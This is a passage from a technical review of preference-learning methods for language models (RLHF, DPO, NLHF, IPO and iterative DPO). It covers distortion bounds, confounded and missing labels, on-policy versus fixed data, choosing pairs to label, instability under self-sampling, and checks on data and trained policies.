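RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of the expression, or 5.5 for $B=\ln 99$. With a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in $B$, and it is unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

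A small version of their construction shows why the constraint matters. Suppose 95% of people have rewards of 1, 0 and 4.6 for responses a, b and c, and the other 5% have rewards of 0, 4.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.95 for a and 0.23 for b, and labellers prefer a to b 69.5% of the time. But b beats c 5.9% of the time, while a beats c 5.0% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers b to c and is indifferent between a and c.

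If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the fitted reward of b is 0.17 higher than that of a. Suppose c came from a stronger model, and the reference policy never produces it but produces a and b equally often. The KL penalty then rules out c, and with $\beta=0.05$ both methods produce b 97% of the time. The average reward falls from 0.59 to 0.25, although a policy that always produced a would average 0.95. Comparing every response with one fixed response from another model, as NVIDIA did for its chat specialist, creates this kind of comparison graph. Whether it does harm there depends on whether the judge's verdicts mix several standards.

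Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem by not fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy within the same KL distance of the reference. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit. They first show that the average preference for $y$ over $y'$ satisfies

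$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac14\,\bar r(y)-\ell\,\bar r(y'),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(B)-\tfrac12}{B}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over people. Since the NLHF policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, $\tfrac14\bar r(\pi_{\text{NLHF}})-\ell\,\bar r(\pi_{\text{best}})$ can't be negative. The ratio of the two average rewards is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the expression above.

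In the example, NLHF would choose a because a beats b head to head, but it needs comparisons of a with b to do so. When the labels do not come from a single reward, a connected comparison graph is not enough, and each pair needs its own labels or a preference model that predicts them.

These distortion figures also depend on a zero point for each person's reward and a common unit for comparing rewards between people, and pairwise labels identify neither. The exponential result for RLHF relies on a data distribution very different from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the responses come from the reference policy.

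### Who judged which pair

Chat users often write the prompts themselves and then judge the responses. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and its two responses like the treatment in a medical trial, and the label as the outcome. Each person has a potential label for every prompt and pair of responses, but we observe only the labels for what that person saw. To infer the rest without confounding, we need the assignment of prompts and responses to people to be independent of their potential labels, so no hidden trait can affect both what people judge and how they judge it.

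Their example is medical expertise. Experts ask more specialised questions and also prefer detailed answers full of technical terms. Suppose experts prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time and other users 20% of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the everyday ones. Users then prefer the detailed answer $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the time on specialised questions and 26% of the time on everyday ones. A model fitted to these labels will learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, although the question has no effect on anyone's preference.

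This does little harm as long as experts still ask most of the specialised questions, but it matters when a patient asks about a rare disease. The patient prefers the plain answer 80% of the time, but the fitted reward is higher for the technical one by $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, about 1.05. With $\beta=0.1$, either update multiplies the odds of the technical answer by about 35,000.

Assigning prompts to users at random would remove the confounding. If equal numbers of experts and other users judged every question, the detailed answer would win 50% of the time on both kinds of question, and the false link between the question and the preferred style would disappear. But the two groups would still disagree, and the pooled reward would suit neither. To serve both, the developer has to know or infer which group a user belongs to.

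Missing labels create a similar bias. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (2026) that developers show some responses to annotators more often than others, and that labels may be missing for reasons related to the preference. Suppose 75% of users prefer response A to response B, but only 20% of those who prefer A leave a label, compared with 60% of those who prefer B. Each response then gets the same number of votes, and collecting more labels this way would only make the false tie look more certain. Frauen and colleagues suggest modelling the missing data explicitly, testing how sensitive the conclusions are to hidden bias, and reporting a range where the data don't determine a single answer. In this example, 30% of users left a label and half of them chose A. If we assume nothing about the other 70%, we can conclude only that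 between 15% and 85% of users prefer A.

### Combinations that never appear

The second causal condition is positivity, which requires every combination of a prompt and two responses to have some chance of appearing. Text can't meet this literally, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with latent positivity. If a few features of the text determine the reward, it is enough for every combination of feature values to have some chance of appearing. When hidden traits affect both the prompts and the labels, this has to hold separately within each group of people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary for predicting preferences on unseen text. A single linear reward, for example, needs only enough variation in the feature differences.

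They used UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, to test how much rare combinations matter. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then built training sets of response pairs, varying the correlation between the differences in the two scores from 0 to 0.9. The reward models received only the text and the labels. In the conflicting test pairs, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

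| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs were harder even without any correlation in training, so the correlation accounts only for the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the problem. The correlation between the two scores in the full dataset is 0.63. Every combination was still possible in these training sets, so unlimited labels would have fixed the error.

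The second experiment combined this problem with confounding. HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, has one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels added so that both sets covered both objectives. They varied how often the prompt type matched the labeller's objective. The base model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model also had a second network trained to predict the objective from the representation, and training penalised the main model when the prediction was correct.

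| Prompts matching the objective in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The figures are accuracies on pairs in which the prompt type did not match the objective. Better architecture helped as long as training included some mismatched examples. When it included none (100%), as in the original dataset, the adversarial model was the worst of the three. All three models were given each labeller's objective, which developers usually don't know, so these results probably understate the difficulty with ordinary chat data.

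## Choosing responses and pairs to compare

More labels on the same pairs won't help when the comparisons don't link all the responses, or when a policy starts generating responses that nobody has judged. The developer has to collect different comparisons, and so has to choose which model generates the responses, which pairs labellers see and how many labels each pair gets.

In the example where labellers compared only a with b and c with d, labels on any pair with one response from each group would determine the missing ratio $k$. Spreading 100 labels over all four such pairs, instead of putting them all on one, makes the estimate for each pair less precise, but the comparisons then form closed loops that can be used to test the Bradley-Terry model. Sampling both responses independently from the trained policy with $k=1$ would also work, because on average half the pairs would contain one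 response from each group.

### Iterative DPO

Iterative or online DPO relies on that kind of sampling. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller picks one. In practice this is usually a reward model or another language model.
3. The developer minimises the DPO loss on the new records, still measuring log-ratios against the original reference.
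4. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round.

In the third step, some developers instead use the latest policy as the reference, which changes the target. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds by $\exp((r_1-r_2)/\beta)$, so $K$ such rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/K$. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, two rounds give the optimum for $\beta=0.5$, and ten rounds give a policy that writes C 99.9% of the time.

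In a simplified model with Gaussian policies, Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that DPO with a refreshed reference converges to the single best response. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, regard the same behaviour as a flaw because the policy never converges to $\pi^*$. They disagree about the goal, since a developer who wants only the best answer may welcome this behaviour. However, $\beta$ then no longer sets how far the policy moves.

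The labeller matters as well, since a policy that a fixed reward model judges in every round converges on that model's preferences.

### How each round can improve the next

Suppose the reference policy chooses A 99% of the time and B 1%, while the optimal policy with $\beta=0.25$ chooses each half the time. The reward difference is then $0.25\ln 99$, about 1.15, and labellers prefer B 76% of the time. If the developer draws both responses from the reference policy, only about 2% of pairs contain both A and B. A batch of 10,000 pairs therefore yields about 198 informative labels, which give an estimate of the optimal policy's log-odds with a standard error of 0.67. After one round, the trained policy's probability of choosing B will probably lie between a third and two thirds.

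Nearly half the pairs drawn from that new policy contain both responses, so a second batch of 10,000 pairs yields almost 5,000 informative labels and cuts the standard error to 0.13. Drawing both batches from the reference policy would leave the standard error at 0.47, and matching the second batch would take about 250,000 pairs from the reference policy.

Kim, Yun and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume Bradley-Terry labels from an exact labeller, a fixed reference and policies whose logits are the reference's plus a linear function of features. The class must contain $\pi^*$, whose parameters lie within a distance $R$ of the reference's, and the features must vary in every direction under $\pi^*$. They measure coverage by the smallest $C$ for which

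$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features of responses sampled from $\pi$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst such value over sampling policies whose parameters are within $r$ of the optimal ones. It equals 1 at $r=0$, can't exceed $e^{2r}$, and must not grow too irregularly in between.

If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the optimum, a round with $n$ labels brings it within $r_{k+1}$, where

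$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects the other constants. Once $n$ is large enough for the first round to reduce the distance, coverage improves, which makes the second round's bound smaller still. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size.

The total number of labels needed for a parameter error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and some logarithms, is

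$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\lesssim\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\ln\frac R\varepsilon\Big)$$

when $\beta$ is about $1/R$. With $C(R)=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900. Nobody should budget with such figures, since the bound for one round includes a factor of about 2,800 before it accounts for the number of features. The scaling is the useful part. Poor initial coverage multiplies the whole cost of offline learning, but on-policy learning mostly pays for it while the policy is still far from the optimum. Both need roughly $C(R)$ labels to get started, so iteration doesn't rescue a model that almost never writes a good response.

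The offline bound is a worst case, and it applies only to learners who label pairs exactly as the reference generates them. In the example with A and B, a developer could discard pairs of identical responses before paying for labels. Offline training would then need 250,000 generated pairs but only 5,000 labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues also prove that a designed sampler can remove the dependence on coverage in two rounds. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen in advance to spread the comparisons over all feature directions. But the developer would have to compute that distribution over every possible response to every prompt, so the sampler in this form isn't feasible for text.

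### On-policy against fixed data

Several papers argued for on-policy data in 2024. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that a mismatch between the training data and the starting model hurt DPO more than PPO. Tang and colleagues attributed some of DPO's weakness to its lack of on-policy exploration, and Tajwar and colleagues concluded that methods with on-policy sampling generally work better.

Kim, Yun and colleagues' own experiments are consistent with this. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labels from a reward model, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%. On summarisation, where the fixed dataset was the first on-policy batch, extra passes soon stopped improving the model and then made it worse. But each on-policy round also adds new labels, while extra passes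 reuse the old ones. A fairer control would label three times as many responses from the starting model.

The advantage isn't universal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, with each round using either the model's own responses or responses from UltraFeedback. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives the change in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points. The second column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to UltraFeedback's before that round of training.

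| Starting model | Own responses preferred | Gain from fixed data | Gain from own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| – after a round on fixed data | 66% | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| – after a round on its own data | 69% | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned only) | 40% | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| – after a round on fixed data | 66% | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| – after a round on its own data | 58% | 8.5 | 5.5 |
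| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| – after a round on fixed data | 25% | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| – after a round on its own data | 23% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the first round, on-policy data were three times as effective as fixed data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round of training on the fixed data, Zephyr also benefited more from on-policy data.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In "preference injection", the model writes few good responses and needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In "preference fine-tuning", it already writes reasonable responses and benefits more from high-quality ones. To separate the effects of quality and diversity from that of on-policy sampling, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, a stronger model, which were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. Zephyr gained 5.4 points from them in the first round, about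 as much as from its own responses. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's responses, 3.0 from UltraFeedback's and 12.5 from its own. Quality therefore explains only part of the second-round advantage of Zephyr's own responses over UltraFeedback's.

Their test for the stage uses the second column of the table, and selects the fixed responses for training if the judge usually prefers them. (The formula for this score is reversed in the caption to their results.) The test picks the better source in eight of the nine rows and in all six cases with two further models. It fails only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own data. The test is useful, but it doesn't need the stage theory, because it amounts to training on whichever source's responses the judge prefers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be in either stage,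 depending on the fixed dataset and the judge.

The results also fit Kim, Yun and colleagues' theory reasonably well. In their theory, the offline data come from the starting model, whereas UltraFeedback's responses come from other models and may include good ones that Zephyr rarely writes. One round of training on UltraFeedback could move Zephyr close enough to the optimum for its own samples to become informative.

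Two other papers consider responses that the model being trained is unlikely to generate. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs generated by the smaller aya-3B, much less than from pairs it generated itself. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B's responses may simply have been worse. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) hypothesises that DPO can fail when the model assigns very low probability to the preferred responses, and that supervised fine-tuning on some of them first could help.

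### The quality of the preferred response

Experiments from 2025 suggest that the quality of the preferred response in each pair matters much more than that of the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the preferred response from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always preferred, improving the rejected response from worst to second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

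Datasets with a larger quality gap between the two responses usually have better preferred responses as well, so the benefit often attributed to the gap may come from the preferred responses. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar raised it by 7 to 9 points. Mixing in 10% of pairs with on-policy rejected responses added 4.9 points when the preferred responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor, and mixing in 20% did no better.

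The paper also analyses a form of online DPO in which the preferred responses are fixed and the current policy writes only the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient stays near one half for every record. The rejected responses then contribute the average of $\nabla\ln\pi$ over the policy's own samples, which is zero, as in the policy-gradient derivation. This leaves roughly supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty, so sampling fresh rejected responses adds little. In the experiment, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning 35.8%.

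The choice of pairs can still matter despite these results, because AlpacaEval measures how good a model's answers are, not whether the odds between ordinary answers match $\pi^*$.

### Selecting pairs before labelling

Generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge it. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating many responses to each prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. They choose the distribution of pairs $D$ that minimises

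$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ from the identification condition measures how much information the labelled pairs give about each direction in parameter space. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes an inverse restricted to the identifiable directions. The policy's Fisher information, $I$, measures how much a small parameter change alters the policy's probabilities. The criterion is large when the labelled pairs give little information about a direction that strongly affects the policy.

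With one prompt and a separate logit for each response, it reduces to

$$\frac1{\beta^2}\sum_{i<j}\pi^*_i\,\pi^*_j\,R_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is proportional to the squared error in the estimated reward difference between $i$ and $j$, if all labels are equally noisy. In a chain or star, $R_{ij}$ is the sum of $1/w$ along the path between the two responses, where $w$ is each comparison's share of the labels. The criterion therefore weights each error by how often two draws from the optimal policy would produce that pair.

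For the four-response example, where $\beta=1$ and the optimal policy is $(3,1,9,3)/16$:

| Comparisons | Fiedler value | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chain a–b–c–d, 1% of labels on b–c | 0.010 | 19.4 |
| b against each of the others, equal shares | 0.333 | 1.65 |
| Chain a–b–c–d, equal shares | 0.195 | 1.48 |
| c against each of the others, equal shares | 0.333 | 1.09 |
| All six pairs, equal shares | 0.667 | 0.91 |

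The two stars have the same Fiedler value, but the one centred on b needs about 50% more labels to reach the same bound. The optimal policy rarely produces b, so labels used to measure b precisely do little to improve the policy.

Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the regret of DPO is at most a constant times the criterion divided by $n$. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for any training method, averaged over a prior on the true parameters, so a better algorithm can reduce the regret from badly chosen pairs by only a constant factor. The constants hide an important difference between pairs. $\Sigma_D$ gives the same weight to a pair that splits labellers evenly and one that they judge 99 to 1, but a label on the second pair carries about 25 times less information about the reward difference. The theorem also requires the responses to each prompt to differ in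 every identifiable direction, which is a demanding condition when the pool is small and the model is large.

The ideal design depends on the unknown $\theta^*$, so the practical version uses the reference policy's parameters instead. Han and colleagues prove that the practical design is nearly as good as the ideal one if those parameters are close to $\theta^*$. In the example, the reference is uniform, so the practical version would compare all six pairs equally often.

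In simulations, the practical version did nearly as well as the ideal one. It had 4% to 44% less regret than Dope, an earlier design method, and 58% to 61% less than a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Choosing responses in proportion to their reference probability did badly because it kept comparing the same few common responses.

The language-model tests are less demanding. On IMDb film reviews, GPT-2-large achieved more reward at a given KL divergence when trained on 175 selected comparisons than on 175 arbitrary ones. On Anthropic's HH data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on a selected 50% or 60% of the pairs beat one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. The HH experiment used only existing pairs, so it didn't test the proposal to generate a large pool of responses and then choose pairs within each prompt. Neither experiment tested another selection method for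 comparison.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection in online DPO, and its title suggests a less encouraging result for active selection. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) picks the pair with the largest value of $\sigma(-\hat z)\,\Delta q$, where $\hat z$ estimates the current DPO margin and $\Delta q$ is the difference in a utility score. This favours pairs with a large utility difference that the model doesn't yet rank confidently. But the method needs a score for every response before selection, so it saves more training effort than labelling effort.

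### When self-sampling becomes unstable

Kim, Yun and colleagues' guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a fixed reference. Chen and colleagues study what can happen without these assumptions, mainly for IPO. IPO's target depends on which responses each response is compared with in the data, even when a single reward explains every label.

Suppose two good responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the first beats the second 75% of the time, and both almost always beat a third. If 90% of the opponents are the third response, the two good ones have nearly the same average win rate. With $\beta=0.05$, IPO makes the first only 1.6 times as likely as the second. If the policy then stops producing the third response and every opponent is one of the two good ones, IPO with the same $\beta$ makes the first 148 times as likely as the second, even though the preferences haven't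 changed.

In one model of repeated training, a share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference is a geometric mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the current policy and $1-\alpha$ to the original reference. If labellers' preferences are strictly ordered and strengthen with distance in the ranking, using the current policy alone as the reference ($\alpha=1$) makes the policy collapse onto the top response. With $\alpha<1$, the policy keeps some variety but becomes more concentrated as $\lambda/\big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$ grows.

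Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate instead. If each response in a cycle of three beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, the balanced policy is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

The three groups with rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produced two-to-one majorities, so $a=1/6$. With a fixed reference and only on-policy data, the policy keeps cycling among the responses if $\beta$ is below about 0.096. At $\beta=0.05$, taking half the responses from a fixed uniform source is just enough to make the balanced policy stable again.

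Chen and colleagues used quality scores from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset to build 118 cyclic and 4,924 ordered sets of preferences, each over four responses, and simulated these dynamics on them. Larger $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillation on the cyclic sets and less varied policies on the ordered sets. They didn't train language models on these preferences, and they created the cycles by choosing a quality attribute at random for each pair. The simulations therefore support the stability analysis but provide little evidence about how often real pipelines fail.

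They report similar dynamics for DPO. However, with Bradley-Terry labels, unlimited data and a fixed reference, DPO has the same target for any full-support distribution of pairs, so the target stays at $\pi^*$ under repeated sampling. The target can then concentrate or cycle only if the reference is refreshed or no single reward explains the labels.

Evidence from trained models is limited. In Kim, Yun and colleagues' chat experiments, REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and refreshes its reference each round, peaked at a 43.8% win rate in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the accumulated reward was still improving at 44.1%, though the difference is small. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with SLiC-HF, another preference loss, Llama-3's win rate fell much further, from 28.9% to 12.7%, when a round of training on its own responses followed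 a round on fixed data. The same sequence worked well with DPO, so the loss function may have caused the drop.

### Checks on the data and the trained policy

Before training, a developer can check how well the comparisons link the possible responses. Counting the connected components for each prompt is easy but not very informative, because a dataset with one pair per prompt never links them all. A better check is to sample responses from the reference policy, represent them by the features or gradients that the model uses, and test whether the differences within labelled pairs span the differences among the samples. This can reveal a property that never varies within a pair, but it can't show that the features are the right ones.

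Labelling the same pairs more than once shows how noisy the judgements are. If labellers choose the better response with probability $p$, two independent labels agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Labelling 500 pairs twice estimates the agreement rate to within about four percentage points. If all pairs are alike, 75% agreement implies that $p$ is about 0.85, so a model that predicts near-certainty on most of those pairs is overconfident. If different people supply the two labels, low agreement could mean either noise or lasting differences of opinion. Asking some labellers to judge the same pair again helps to separate the two, though they may remember their first answer. Repeated labels provide no information about responses outside the chosen pairs.

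A second judge, such as a reward model, is a cheaper but weaker substitute. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open preference datasets with a reward model. In four of them, the preferred response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs, which they read partly as a sign of faulty labels. But if the original label and the reward model were each right 85% of the time and made independent errors, they would still agree on only about 75% of pairs. Pairs on which they disagree are worth relabelling, but the disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong.

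After training, the developer should estimate the KL divergence on the policy's own samples and plot the distribution of the log-ratios as well as their mean. For the policy that writes a strange response 10% of the time when its reference probability is $e^{-50}$, the mean is an unremarkable 4.7, but the plot would show nine samples in ten near −0.1 and one in ten near 47.7. A large log-ratio shows where the policy has changed, but someone has to judge whether the change is an improvement. A few hundred samples will also miss rare failures. If none of 300 samples has some defect, its true rate could be as high as 1%.

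The probability of responses outside the dataset is harder to measure. The developer can sample from the reference and the trained policy, and compare how many responses in each set have no close match among the labelled ones. Adding up the policy's probabilities for the stored responses doesn't work for long text, because the total is close to zero both before and after training. An increase in unmatched responses suggests that probability has moved outside the dataset, as does a fall in the log-probabilities of both responses in the training pairs. The DPO loss may not reveal either change. These measurements also can't distinguish a better response that the model inferred from a bad one that it produced by chance. Labellers can make that distinction by comparing some of the unmatched responses with familiar ones, which also adds the missing comparisons to the dataset.

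The last check is to refit the model with different weights on the pairs, for example by doubling the weight of one data source. If a single Bradley-Terry reward generated the labels and the model can represent it, the weights don't affect the optimum as long as every comparison keeps some weight. If the fitted model changes more than it does under random reweighting, that suggests one of those assumptions has failed or training stopped before reaching the optimum. To save compute, the developer can refit a small reward model on frozen features, though that tests the small model's limitations and not the policy's.

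A stable result is weaker evidence. In the example where labellers preferred the higher-ranked response 90% of the time on every pair, no reward fits all three pairs. Yet a dataset with only two of them would give the same policy under any positive weights.
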